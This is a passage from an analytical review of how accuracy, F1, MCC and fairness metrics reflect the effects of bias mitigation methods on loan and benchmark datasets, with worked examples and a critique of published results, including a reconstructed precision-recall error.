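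A more basic limitation of AUROC for fairness research is that it evaluates scores, not decisions. Reject option classification changes only the decisions, so an AUROC calculated from the model's scores would be the same before and after, however many people gained or lost a loan. Yao and Shepperd set AUROC aside for the related reason that it describes a whole family of classifiers with different cut-offs, and an organisation can use only one of them.

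Li also objects that MCC is too conservative, citing a classifier that gets seven of ten cases right but has an MCC of only 0.36. That score looks reasonable, because the figures imply four positive and six negative cases, so labelling every case negative would already get six right. Li's better argument is that precision and negative predictive value depend partly on the population, so a good model need not have high values of both. This is a reason to avoid MCC when judging a model apart from any particular population, but a lender is affected by the precision it gets among its own applicants.

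### Confidence intervals and small groups

Chicco and Jurman tested five classifiers on gene-expression data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. The support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, came last with an MCC of 0.29. In the 2021 paper, which uses the same data and much the same procedure, a support vector machine came second of four with 0.42. Both figures are averages over ten random splits of the data, and each test set had only about 12 people, so different splits probably account for much of the gap.

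An MCC from a small test set is a rough estimate, and a confidence interval measures its uncertainty. Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, describe two ways to calculate this interval. The simpler method treats the four confusion-matrix counts as a random sample and calculates how much MCC changes when each cell's share of the total changes slightly. It then combines these sensitivities with the sampling variation of the shares to get a standard error. The 95% interval is MCC ± 1.96 standard errors.

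This assumes that the estimates spread symmetrically around the true value, but MCC must lie between −1 and 1, and its sampling distribution is often skewed. The second method therefore applies Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + MCC) / (1 − MCC)], which stretches the scale near both ends. It calculates the interval for z and converts its limits back to MCC. The table shows the intervals from both methods for the loan example and for a test set ten times as large with the same proportions.

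| | People | MCC | Simple interval | Fisher interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue group | 40 | 0.22 | −0.08 to 0.52 | −0.09 to 0.49 |
| All applicants | 100 | 0.29 | 0.11 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.47 |
| Ten times as many applicants | 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.35 |

The interval for the blue group includes 0, so forty applicants are too few to show that the model predicts repayment in that group better than chance, let alone detect a modest change after mitigation.

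Comparing a model before and after mitigation needs a different calculation, because both sets of decisions concern the same people. Itaya and colleagues use eight cells instead of four, one for each combination of first decision, second decision and true label. Suppose mitigation approves eight more of the 100 applicants, and four of those eight would repay. MCC then falls from 0.294 to 0.263. Treating the two values as coming from separate samples gives a margin of error of about ±0.27 for the difference. The simple version of the paired method gives a smaller margin, ±0.11, because most applicants received the same decision both times. The fall of 0.03 is well within even that smaller margin.

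These methods rely on large samples and can fail badly in small ones. If a model makes no mistakes on ten people, five from each class, MCC is 1, the estimated standard error is 0, and the simple interval contains only 1. A Bayesian calculation avoids this false certainty. *Classifier uncertainty* (Tötsch and Hoffmann, 2021) describes one that starts by treating every possible set of four cell probabilities as equally plausible, then updates this distribution with the observed counts. The result is a distribution of plausible confusion matrices, from which a researcher can calculate MCC or any other metric. Lovell and colleagues apply a similar model to a classifier of cocaine samples that made no errors on 26 positive cases. Its observed TPR is 1, but values down to about 0.8 remain plausible for future samples.

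Lovell and colleagues stress that this uncertainty depends on the number of cases in each class, not on how evenly the classes are balanced. A group that is 1% of a very large test set may have enough people for a precise estimate, while a group that is 40% of a hundred applicants does not. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many people from the group.

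## Why accuracy can stay still when bias mitigation changes decisions

Accuracy is 1 − (FP + FN)/N, where FP is the number of wrongful approvals, FN is the number of wrongful refusals, and N is the number of people in the test data. It depends only on the total number of errors, so it doesn't change when one kind of error replaces the other. Suppose a mitigation method makes a lender refuse 100 applicants it would have approved, 50 who would repay and 50 who would default. Accuracy stays the same because 50 correct decisions have become errors and 50 errors have become correct decisions.

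### The larger class has the larger weight

Call people with the favourable label qualified and everyone else unqualified. The true negative rate, TNR = 1 − FPR, is the share of unqualified people whom the classifier refuses. True positives make up p·TPR of the population and true negatives (1 − p)·TNR, where p is the base rate, so

accuracy = p·TPR + (1 − p)·TNR

For the lender's model, this is 0.60 · 0.60 + 0.40 · 0.70 = 0.64. Accuracy is therefore an average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each class, as both *Performance metrics in machine learning* and *Mind your prevalence!* point out. The two classes count equally only when the base rate is 50%.

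When TPR and FPR both change, accuracy changes by p·(change in TPR) − (1 − p)·(change in FPR). It stays constant if TPR falls by (1 − p)/p percentage points for every point that FPR falls.

| Dataset | Base rate | Accuracy if everyone is refused | Fall in TPR offset by a one-point fall in FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 12.7% | 87.3% | 6.9 points |
| Mep | 17.2% | 82.8% | 4.8 points |
| Default | 22.1% | 77.9% | 3.5 points |
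| Adult | 24.8% | 75.2% | 3.0 points |
| Compas | 54.5% | 45.5% | 0.8 points |
| German | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0.4 points |

On Bank, a method could cut TPR from 0.80 to about 0.66 without changing accuracy if FPR fell from 0.10 to 0.08. On German, by contrast, a one-point rise in TPR offsets a 2.3-point rise in FPR, so accuracy can stay the same while the classifier approves many more bad risks.

### Refusing everyone

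A classifier that refuses everyone in the Bank data has 87.3% accuracy and an SPD, EOD and AOD of 0. It would look excellent in a paper that reported only these metrics, but its F1 for the favourable class is 0, its macro-F1 is 0.47, and its MCC is 0 by the usual convention.

More worryingly, the useful classifier from the earlier tables, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, is only 1.4 points more accurate on Bank than refusing everyone. Its accuracy is 88.7%, whereas its F1 is 0.64 and its MCC is 0.60.

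*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) reports the accuracy of predicting the same label for everyone as a minimum for a trained model to reach. This minimum is 75.6% on its version of Adult, from giving everyone the unfavourable label, and 89.1% on a law-school dataset, from giving everyone the favourable label.

Mitigation can come close to this extreme in practice. *Reranking individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) applied seven methods, with default settings, to a neural network trained on Adult. One of them, learning fair representations (LFR), replaces each record with a new one meant to carry as little information as possible about the protected attribute. LFR reduced SPD from 0.26 to 0.005, while accuracy fell only from 0.806 to 0.766. However, the resulting model approved just 0.5% of people, in a dataset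 where 23.9% have the favourable label. Even if every approval was correct, recall was about 2% and F1 about 0.04.

### Three sets of decisions about 1,000 people

Less extreme changes are harder to notice. Suppose 240 of 1,000 people are qualified, which is close to the proportion in the Adult dataset. The table compares an original classifier with two mitigated versions, one stricter and one more lenient.

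| | Original | Stricter | More lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 144 | 96 | 192 |
| False positives | 61 | 15 | 144 |
| False negatives | 96 | 144 | 48 |
| True negatives | 699 | 745 | 616 |
| Selection rate | 20.5% | 11.1% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy | 0.843 | 0.841 | 0.808 |
| Precision | 0.702 | 0.865 | 0.571 |
| Recall | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| F1, favourable class | 0.647 | 0.547 | 0.667 |
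| F1, unfavourable class | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.865 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.766 |
| MCC | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.552 |

The stricter version approves 48 fewer qualified people, a third of the qualified people the original approved. It also approves 46 fewer unqualified people, so it makes only two more errors in total. Accuracy falls by 0.002 and F1 by 0.100.

The more lenient version approves 48 more qualified people, halving the number wrongly refused, but also approves 83 more unqualified people. Accuracy falls by 0.035, more than seventeen times as much as under the stricter version, while F1 rises slightly and MCC hardly changes. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would choose the stricter version.

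For the more lenient version, F1 for the favourable class rises by 0.019 but F1 for the unfavourable class falls by 0.034, so macro-F1, the average of the two, falls. Whether the method appears to help or hurt therefore depends on whether a paper reports macro-F1 or F1 for the favourable class.

MCC also changes little under the stricter version. It falls by 6%, compared with 15% for F1, because the rise in precision partly makes up for the fall in recall. Informedness (TPR − FPR), which does not include precision, falls much further, from 0.52 to 0.38.

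Whether accuracy is misleading here depends on whose losses count. The 48 qualified people who no longer get a loan under the stricter version are worse off. But a lender that earns one unit from a good loan and loses one on a default is almost indifferent, because its profit falls only from 83 units to 81. If a default costs five units, the stricter version turns a loss of 161 units into a profit of 21, while the more lenient version leads to a loss of 528. For that lender, accuracy understates the cost of leniency, and F1 and MCC understate it even more. The case against relying on accuracy is strongest when the aim of a study is to find out how mitigation affects the people seeking a favourable decision.

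### The overall selection rate explains the disagreement

The base rate p is fixed on a given test set, so the accuracy and the selection rate q together determine the whole confusion matrix. With the counts expressed as shares of the population, the denominator of F1 is p + q and the errors add up to 1 − accuracy, so

F1 = 1 − (1 − accuracy) / (p + q)

For the original classifier, F1 is 1 − 0.157 / (0.240 + 0.205) = 0.647. The stricter version does much worse on F1 than on accuracy because almost the same error rate is divided by a smaller number.

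If two classifiers select the same number of people on the same test data, the one with more true positives has higher accuracy, F1, macro-F1 and MCC, though the size of the improvement can differ between metrics. Mitigation can therefore lead these metrics to rank the original and mitigated classifiers differently only if it changes the total number of people selected.

Goethals and colleagues' results for the Adult dataset show how large such changes can be. The values in the last column come from applying the formula to their figures, assuming the test data had the dataset's base rate of 23.9%.

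| Method | Selection rate | Accuracy | SPD (absolute) | Implied F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 0.806 | 0.260 | 0.60 |
| Disparate impact remover | 17.4% | 0.825 | 0.164 | 0.58 |
| Separate cut-offs for each sex | 16.7% | 0.793 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 15.1% | 0.770 | 0.046 | 0.41 |
| LFR | 0.5% | 0.766 | 0.005 | about 0.04 at most |
| Reject option classification | 39.3% | 0.728 | 0.055 | 0.57 |

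Equalized odds post-processing and LFR differ by 0.004 in accuracy but by at least 0.37 in F1. Reject option classification has the lowest accuracy in the table but the third-highest F1. The disparate impact remover, which edits feature values but keeps people in the same order within each group, raises accuracy and slightly lowers F1.

Goethals and colleagues object to comparing accuracy across methods when selection rates differ this much, because most organisations can approve only a roughly fixed number of people. A lower accuracy may mean that the model ranks people less well, or only that it approves a different number of them. They would compare the models' scores by AUROC and set the cut-offs afterwards. On Adult, AUROC clearly separates LFR from the other methods. LFR's AUROC is 0.623 overall and about 0.50 within each sex, so it ranked men among men, and women among women, almost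 at random. The three post-processing methods all keep the original model's AUROC of 0.843, although their accuracies range from 0.728 to 0.793. Comparing AUROC suits an organisation that will choose its own cut-off.

### Methods that lower, raise or redistribute approvals

Methods that remove information about the protected attribute often lower the selection rate when the favourable class is rare. A model with less information gives people more similar scores, closer to the base rate, so fewer people reach a 50% cut-off when the base rate is 24%. This probably explains part of LFR's result on Adult. Adversarial debiasing trains a model to predict the label while preventing a second model from guessing the protected attribute. In the same experiment, it lowered the selection rate from 24.7% to 16.1%. Where most people have the favourable label, the same mechanism should raise the selection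 rate. On the law-school data, where the base rate is 89%, both methods raised it, but only from 95.4% to about 97%. Prejudice remover probably belongs with these methods, since Chen and colleagues (2023) found that it raised average precision and lowered average recall.

Methods that balance the two labels in the training data, such as Fair-SMOTE, push the selection rate towards 50%. Fair-SMOTE should therefore raise that rate on Adult and Bank and lower it on German.

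Reweighing mainly redistributes approvals. In the example of the ten job applicants, it leaves the overall success rate at 60%. Separate cut-offs can do the same if the organisation chooses them to keep the total number of approvals constant.

However, a method's name does not reliably indicate whether it will raise or lower the selection rate. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, also applied reject option classification to a neural network on Adult, and their version approved about 9% of people instead of 39%. They used their own implementation and tuned its settings to match the accuracy and fairness of other methods. LFR approved about 18% in their experiment, compared with 0.5% in the other. Readers can see which way the selection rate moved if a study reports it before and after mitigation.

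### When one group's gain cancels another's loss

If the overall selection rate and the number of true positives stay the same, so does every pooled metric (one computed on all groups together). For example, suppose the 1,000 people are 600 men, of whom 180 are qualified, and 400 women, of whom 60 are qualified. A mitigation method refuses ten qualified men whom the original classifier approved and approves ten qualified women whom it refused.

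| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men approved (of 180) | 118 | 108 |
| Qualified women approved (of 60) | 26 | 36 |
| True positives, both groups | 144 | 144 |
| TPR, men | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| TPR, women | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| EOD | −0.22 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| F1, favourable class | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| MCC | 0.550 | 0.550 |

Replacing accuracy with F1 or MCC therefore does not reveal this kind of change. This is not necessarily a defect, since the lender has as many good customers as before and EOD measures the improvement in fairness. But the pooled metrics do not show that equal treatment was achieved by rejecting ten men who would have repaid, and a fairness metric measures only the gap between the groups. Readers need the rates for each group to see who gained and who lost.

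Even those rates can conceal changes within a group. If a method refuses ten qualified men and approves ten other qualified men in their place, no pooled, group or fairness metric changes. Krco and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They compared methods with similar accuracy and fairness on five datasets and recorded whose decisions each method changed. The people affected by every method made up less than 9% of those affected by at least one.

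Running the same method again can also change the decisions for different people. On the Adult dataset, an in-processing method called exponentiated gradient reduction changed 18.9% of decisions in an average run, but only 0.06% of people received a changed decision in all ten runs. An applicant's outcome may therefore depend on the random numbers used in training, even though the published accuracy and fairness would look much the same.

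### Levelling down

Levelling down means achieving fairness by worsening the outcomes of the better-off group without helping the worse-off group, and accuracy can fail to reveal it. In the example above, if a method refuses 40 qualified and 38 unqualified men whom the original classifier approved, and leaves every decision about women unchanged, TPR becomes 0.43 for both sexes. EOD is then 0, and SPD shrinks from 0.17 to 0.04. Accuracy falls by only 0.002, to 0.841. F1 falls from 0.647 to 0.567 and MCC from 0.550 to 0.517. These drops give some warning, but they do not show which group lost.

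Krco and colleagues' results on Adult include a case very much like this:

| Method | Accuracy | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| LFR | 81.7% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 83.2% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Reject option classification | 82.3% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

Accuracy varies by only 1.5 points among the three mitigated models, and all three select men and women at nearly equal rates. But LFR doubles the selection rate for women, while reject option classification leaves it unchanged and cuts the rate for men by two thirds.

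*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found a similar danger in a deployed system, which Meta introduced under a legal settlement to reduce differences between groups in who sees certain advertisements. In tests with real advertisements, the system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement's metrics do not require Meta to keep total views from falling.

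In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how common levelling down is on the benchmark datasets. They tested eight mitigation methods, including reweighing, adversarial debiasing, equalized odds post-processing and Fair-SMOTE, on the Adult, Compas, German, Bank and Mep datasets. These datasets give eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. With four types of model for each, there were 32 tasks and 256 combinations of method and task. They ran each combination 20 times on random splits of the data and tested whether each group's rates differed significantly from those without mitigation.

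| Rate | Privileged group: fell | Privileged group: rose | Unprivileged group: fell | Unprivileged group: rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 133 | 19 | 8 | 164 |
| True positive rate | 130 | 19 | 11 | 142 |
| False positive rate | 117 | 17 | 7 | 156 |

The numbers are counts out of 256, and the remaining combinations had no significant change. The usual pattern, which all eight methods followed, was a loss for the privileged group and a gain for the unprivileged group rather than levelling down. Reweighing was especially consistent, never significantly raising the privileged group's selection rate or lowering the unprivileged group's. On average, it reduced the privileged group's rate from 0.489 to 0.446 and raised the unprivileged group's from 0.348 to 0.385.

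The study also found that, across the 256 combinations, larger improvements in SPD, EOD and AOD were rank-correlated with larger falls in the privileged group's selection rate, TPR and FPR, and with larger rises in all three rates for the unprivileged group. Some of this follows from the definitions, because a gap between two rates can close only if at least one of them moves. The result for the unprivileged group is more informative, because larger fairness improvements would not tend to come with larger gains for that group if levelling down were the main way of improving fairness.

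The pattern was similar in twelve further tasks that used two protected attributes at once. Applying seven methods to each task gave 84 combinations. The selection rate of the most privileged of the four subgroups fell significantly in 41 combinations and rose in 15, while that of the least privileged subgroup rose in 57 and fell in 4. The rate for the second most privileged subgroup rose in 23 and fell in 25.

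Earlier research on images and text had found levelling down. One explanation was that large models fit the fairness constraint almost perfectly on the training data but can meet it on new data only by getting worse for everyone. Chen and colleagues (2025) found an average training error of 9% on their tabular tasks, and the groups' rates moved in the same directions on the training and test data. These results fit the explanation, but the study did not test it directly.

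The study calls its results a "zero-sum" trade-off, which is too strong. Fair-SMOTE raised the unprivileged group's average selection rate by 0.049 and lowered the privileged group's by 0.026, and these methods do not force gains and losses to match. The study also counts results separately for each group, so the counts do not rule out levelling down in individual tasks, such as reject option classification on Adult. It treats a higher false positive rate (FPR) as a benefit to the group because it means more favourable decisions. That is reasonable for a job interview but doubtful for a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

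The study applied mitigation only to the unprivileged group to avoid harming the privileged group. It used MirrorFair, which trains one model on the original data and another on a counterfactual copy, then combines their predictions. Compared with using MirrorFair for everyone, this significantly raised the privileged group's selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and lowered it in one. Accuracy did not change significantly in 28 tasks, and macro-F1 and MCC did not change significantly in 22. SPD was worse in 16 tasks because the privileged group kept its advantage. The overall selection rate rose by 0.033 from the original model, compared with 0.023 for ordinary MirrorFair, a difference of ten approvals per thousand people. A lender with money to spare could accept these extra approvals, but an employer with a fixed number of posts could not.

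A simpler alternative kept decisions for the privileged group unchanged and lowered the cut-off for the unprivileged group until both had the same selection rate. The study dropped this approach because its accuracy was significantly lower than MirrorFair's in 24 of 32 tasks. MCC was lower in only 14 tasks and higher in 4, which might be expected because the method approves more people and the favourable class is often rare. EOD was worse in 21 tasks, which is a better reason to drop the method than its lower accuracy.

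## What experiments found when mitigation was scored with several metrics

Worked examples show that mitigation can change many decisions while barely changing accuracy, but they do not show how often this happens. Two large experiments provide better evidence. Chen and colleagues (2022) scored mitigated classifiers with 11 performance metrics, and Chen and colleagues (2023) compared mitigation for one protected attribute with mitigation for two. Accuracy was not generally insensitive to mitigation in either experiment, but the methods that reduced it most were often not the ones that reduced F1 and MCC most.

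### How often each metric fell

The 2022 study covers 12 mitigation methods. Three of them come in versions that target different fairness metrics, which brings the total to 17. The researchers applied them to eight tasks, each pairing one of five datasets (Adult, Compas, German, Bank and Mep) with a protected attribute. For every task they trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks. Their toolkit supports one of the methods on only six tasks, so there were 938 combinations of method, task and model. They ran each combination 50 times, each time with a new random split of 70% training data and 30% test data.

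The 11 metrics are accuracy, MCC and three versions each of precision, recall and F1: one for the favourable class, one for the unfavourable class and a macro version that averages the two. For each combination, the researchers tested whether the results with mitigation differed significantly from those without it.

Mitigation significantly lowered a performance metric in 53% of the combinations on average, with a range of 42% to 66% depending on the metric. Accuracy had the highest figure, and it fell more often than fairness improved. Mitigation significantly reduced SPD in 59% of the combinations, EOD in 52% and AOD in 50%.

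These percentages show how often each metric fell, but not by how much. A tiny fall can be statistically significant if the metric varies little between runs. The Adult test set has about 13,600 people, so an accuracy of 84% would have a standard deviation of about 0.003 from chance alone. A fall counts as large in the study if it is at least 0.8 standard deviations, which on Adult could be as little as 0.0025. On German, which has 300 people in the test set, a large fall would be about 0.02 or more. Accuracy may therefore have the highest percentage partly because it varies little between runs.

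The average of 53% is also hard to interpret because some of the metrics usually move in opposite directions. A method that approves more people usually raises recall for the favourable class and lowers it for the unfavourable class. The changes in these two recalls had a rank correlation of −0.888.

### Which metrics moved together

Chen and colleagues (2022) also calculated rank correlations between the changes in every pair of metrics across the 938 combinations. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the combinations from the largest fall to the largest rise gives the same order for both metrics.

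| Change in | Correlation with change in accuracy | Correlation with change in MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, favourable class | −0.052 | 0.281 |
| F1, favourable class | 0.412 | 0.672 |
| F1, unfavourable class | 0.531 | 0.453 |
| Macro-precision | 0.881 | 0.522 |
| Macro-recall | 0.267 | 0.853 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.666 | 0.959 |
| MCC | 0.604 | 1 |

The changes that mitigation made to accuracy and to MCC had a rank correlation of 0.604. Squaring this gives 36%, the share of the variation in the ranking of MCC changes that the ranking of accuracy changes accounts for. For macro-F1 and MCC, the share is 92%. The change in macro-F1 therefore predicts the change in MCC fairly well, but the change in F1 for the favourable class alone is a much weaker predictor.

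The correlation between accuracy and recall for the favourable class was close to zero and not statistically significant, so a fall in accuracy in these experiments gave almost no indication of whether qualified people had gained or lost favourable decisions.

The researchers repeated the calculation within each of the 56 combinations of task and model. Macro-F1 correlated significantly and positively with MCC in all 56, while accuracy did so in 37. The other 19 are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem, because each correlation uses only 16 or 17 methods and so has to reach about 0.5 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.6 everywhere, about a quarter of the 56 would still fall below that level by chance.

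### The same methods in a different order

Accuracy and MCC can therefore favour different methods. For each metric, the study ranked the methods from 1 (best preserved) to 17 within each combination of task and model, then averaged the ranks. Here are some of those averages, which the study rounds to whole numbers:

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairway | 2 | 3 | 3 |
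| Disparate impact remover | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Reweighing | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Prejudice remover | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Reject option classification, tuned for AOD | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Reject option classification, tuned for EOD | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Learning fair representations (LFR) | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Fairway, which deletes ambiguous training records and then tunes the model for performance and fairness together, does well on all three metrics, while LFR does badly on all of them. The rankings differ most for reject option classification tuned for EOD, which has an average rank of 11 on accuracy and 3 on MCC. The study calls its accuracy result "11th", but 12 methods have a lower average rank, so it is joint 13th of 17. On MCC it ties with Fairway for first.

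Reject option classification also has an average rank of 2 on macro-recall, the best of any method. This suggests it often approved more people where the favourable class was rare, as it did in Goethals and colleagues' experiment on Adult. Prejudice remover, by contrast, ranks better on accuracy than on macro-F1 or MCC.

Reweighing was the safest method across all 11 metrics. It lowered scores significantly in 27% of cases and by a large amount in 10%, whereas LFR lowered them by a large amount in 89%. According to the researchers, reweighing was safer because it does not change features or labels and so adds no noise to the training data. LFR changes the features, but it significantly improved fairness in 71% of cases, more often than any other method.

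### Mitigating for one attribute or two

A lender may need to be fair with respect to both sex and race, but reducing unfairness on one attribute can increase it on the other. For example, if a method closes the gap between the sexes by approving more white women and fewer non-white men, it widens the gap between the races. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that methods applied to one attribute increased unfairness on the other in 57.5% of cases. They therefore also applied each method to both attributes at once to test whether this reduced performance more than applying it to one.

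The experiments covered 11 methods on Adult, Compas, Default and two editions of the medical survey behind Mep. Nine of the methods, including Fair-SMOTE, also appear in the 2022 study, some with different settings. The other two are MAAT, which combines a model trained for performance with models trained for fairness, and FairMask, which replaces people's protected attributes in the test data with values predicted from their other features. Each experiment used four types of model and 20 random splits of the data.

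The table gives the average relative changes for three methods and for all 11 together. Precision, recall and F1 are macro-averages.

| Method | Attributes | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | One | −0.4% | +1.7% | −3.2% | −3.4% | −5.2% |
| Prejudice remover | Two | −1.6% | +4.3% | −8.5% | −10.4% | −18.5% |
| Fair-SMOTE | One | −5.4% | −7.9% | +7.9% | +1.8% | +0.5% |
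| Fair-SMOTE | Two | −5.4% | −7.9% | +7.2% | +1.5% | −0.5% |
| Reweighing | One | −0.2% | +0.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% | −0.5% |
| Reweighing | Two | −0.2% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| All 11 methods | One | −2.1% | −2.3% | +1.3% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| All 11 methods | Two | −2.4% | −2.4% | +0.5% | −1.7% | −4.3% |

Prejudice remover with two attributes lowers accuracy much less than Fair-SMOTE does, but it lowers F1 and MCC far more. Reweighing has almost no effect on any of the metrics.

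The changes in accuracy and macro-recall reveal what probably happened to the decisions. Macro-recall is the average of the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate, while accuracy weights the same two rates by class size. With a base rate of p, the two changes together give

change in TPR = [2(1 − p) · (change in macro-recall) − (change in accuracy)] / (1 − 2p)

With two attributes, prejudice remover lowered macro-recall by 0.058 and accuracy by 0.014 in absolute terms. On a dataset with Adult's base rate of 23.9%, those changes would mean TPR fell by about 14 percentage points and the false positive rate (FPR) by about 3. Fair-SMOTE raised macro-recall by 0.046 and lowered accuracy by 0.044, which on the same dataset would mean TPR rose by about 22 points and FPR by about 13. Reweighing's changes would mean both rates rose by less than one point. These are rough illustrations,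 because the published changes are averages over five datasets with different base rates.

So prejudice remover behaves like a stricter classifier and Fair-SMOTE like a more lenient one. The favourable class is the minority in four of the five datasets, so being stricter lowers accuracy less than being more lenient does. Datasets like German, where most people have the favourable label, would probably show the reverse. The odd coding of Default does not affect the comparison, since accuracy, macro-F1 and MCC do not depend on which class is positive.

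Prejudice remover's fairness results fit this account, because selection rates cannot differ much between subgroups if a classifier selects few people from any of them. With two attributes, prejudice remover reduced the largest gap in selection rates between subgroups by 41.7%, more than any other method, but reduced the largest gap in true positive rates by only 6.9%.

Accuracy and MCC also differ when mitigation covers only one protected attribute. Calibrated equalized odds, a post-processing method that changes some predictions at random, reduced accuracy by 1.3% and MCC by 10.5% with one attribute. With two, the reductions were smaller, at 0.6% and 5.1%. Reject option classification with one attribute reduced accuracy by 6.7% but raised MCC by 1.9%.

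### Are the losses in F1 and MCC twice as large with two attributes?

Chen and colleagues (2023) found that, on average across all 11 methods, adding a second attribute increased the loss of accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.4%, but increased the loss of F1 from 0.8% to 1.7% and the loss of MCC from 2.0% to 4.3%. They conclude that accuracy alone is inadequate, because the effect on F1 and MCC is about twice as large with two attributes.

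In absolute terms, all these losses are small:

| | One attribute | Two attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.018 | −0.020 |
| Macro-F1 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| MCC | −0.011 | −0.020 |

Accuracy fell at least as much as F1 and MCC in both columns. The losses in F1 and MCC doubled partly because they were small to begin with, since gains under some methods offset losses under others. With one attribute, for example, Fair-SMOTE raised macro-F1 by 0.011, while prejudice remover lowered it by 0.023.

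Most of the increase also comes from one method, prejudice remover, which accounts for about 73% of the additional loss of F1 across the 11 methods and about 59% of the additional loss of MCC. Accuracy is stable for a similar reason. Reject option classification, Fair-SMOTE and the meta fair classifier, which trains a model to satisfy a chosen fairness metric, each lost between 0.044 and 0.079 of accuracy whether they dealt with one attribute or two. Together they account for about four fifths of the average loss of accuracy, so increases under the other methods barely affect that average.

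The next table shows the total absolute loss with two attributes divided by the total with one attribute, first for all the methods and then without these four.

| Methods included | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| All except prejudice remover | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Also without the three methods that lost most accuracy | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The study rounds the changes used in these ratios to three decimal places, so the ratios in the last row are especially rough. Still, for the remaining seven methods there is no sign that a second attribute affects F1 or MCC more than accuracy. The doubling was found in this set of methods and could easily disappear in another.

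A second attribute seems to make some additional loss likely. With two attributes, MCC results were worse under seven of the 11 methods, better under three and unchanged under one. Accuracy results were worse under six, better under three and unchanged under two. The study reports no significance test of the difference between one and two attributes for any performance metric.

Relative changes add another complication. With two attributes, accuracy and MCC both fell by 0.020 on average, but this was 2.4% of accuracy and 4.3% of MCC because MCC starts from a much lower value. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, show how large this effect can be without any mitigation. They damaged the training data for a tree-based model and measured the average change over ten tasks:

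| Training data | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 100 records | −4% | −6% | −21% |
| Missing values, noise and outliers | −4% | −11% | −28% |

When a model gets worse, its accuracy therefore often falls by a small percentage while its MCC falls by a large one. This pattern alone is not evidence of anything specific to mitigation.

A loss of accuracy can also look reassuringly small as a percentage, because a classifier gets most of its accuracy without any skill. On the five datasets in the 2023 study, giving everyone the majority label yields an average accuracy of 0.75, while Xiao and colleagues' unmitigated logistic regressions average about 0.81. Prejudice remover's loss of 0.014 is only 1.6% of total accuracy, but it is about a quarter of the regressions' gain over the majority label. Measured against that gain, the loss of accuracy is serious too, and much of the contrast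 with the 18.5% loss of MCC comes from the choice of denominator.

The averages are thus weak evidence that accuracy doesn't reflect the performance lost when handling two attributes. The differences between individual methods are much stronger evidence that accuracy alone is inadequate, and they also appear with one attribute.

### A correction to precision and recall

In the first version of the 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues made the stronger claim that the effect on precision was about five times as large with two attributes as with one, and the effect on recall about eight times as large. The final version changed the two-attribute figures for precision and recall but kept all the figures for accuracy, F1 and MCC.

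| | One attribute, both versions | Two attributes, first version | Two attributes, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-precision | −2.3% | −11.3% | −2.4% |
| Macro-recall | +1.3% | +11.0% | +0.5% |

In the final version, precision falls by almost the same amount with one attribute as with two, and the gain in recall shrinks instead of growing.

The two sets of figures point to a likely cause. The first version appears to have swapped precision and recall after mitigation, so that it compared the new recall with the old precision and the new precision with the old recall. This would add the same error to every method. Suppose the unmitigated models' macro-precision was 0.089 higher than their macro-recall on average. For prejudice remover, the final version gives a change of −0.058 in recall and +0.033 in precision. The swap would turn these into

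- apparent change in precision = −0.058 − 0.089 = −0.147
- apparent change in recall = 0.033 + 0.089 = 0.122

These figures match those in the first version exactly. The same calculation reproduces that version's precision and recall for all 11 methods to within 0.001.

The mistake would have been hard to notice from the other columns, since a fall in precision with a similar rise in recall is a familiar trade-off that can leave F1 and MCC nearly unchanged. Nobody could have detected it from a single classifier's MCC, because a positive MCC equals √[(2 · macro-precision − 1)(2 · macro-recall − 1)], which stays the same if macro-precision and macro-recall are swapped. The clearest warning was in the results for reweighing. According to the first version, it reduced macro-precision by 11.4% and raised macro-recall by 13.7% with two attributes, but changed both by less than half a percent with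 one.

For some methods, the correction reverses the direction of the change. Prejudice remover raises macro-recall by 18.7% in the first version but lowers it by 8.5% in the final version. Chen and colleagues had also suggested that recall generally rose because mitigation improved predictions for underrepresented groups, but the final figures show very little of that rise.

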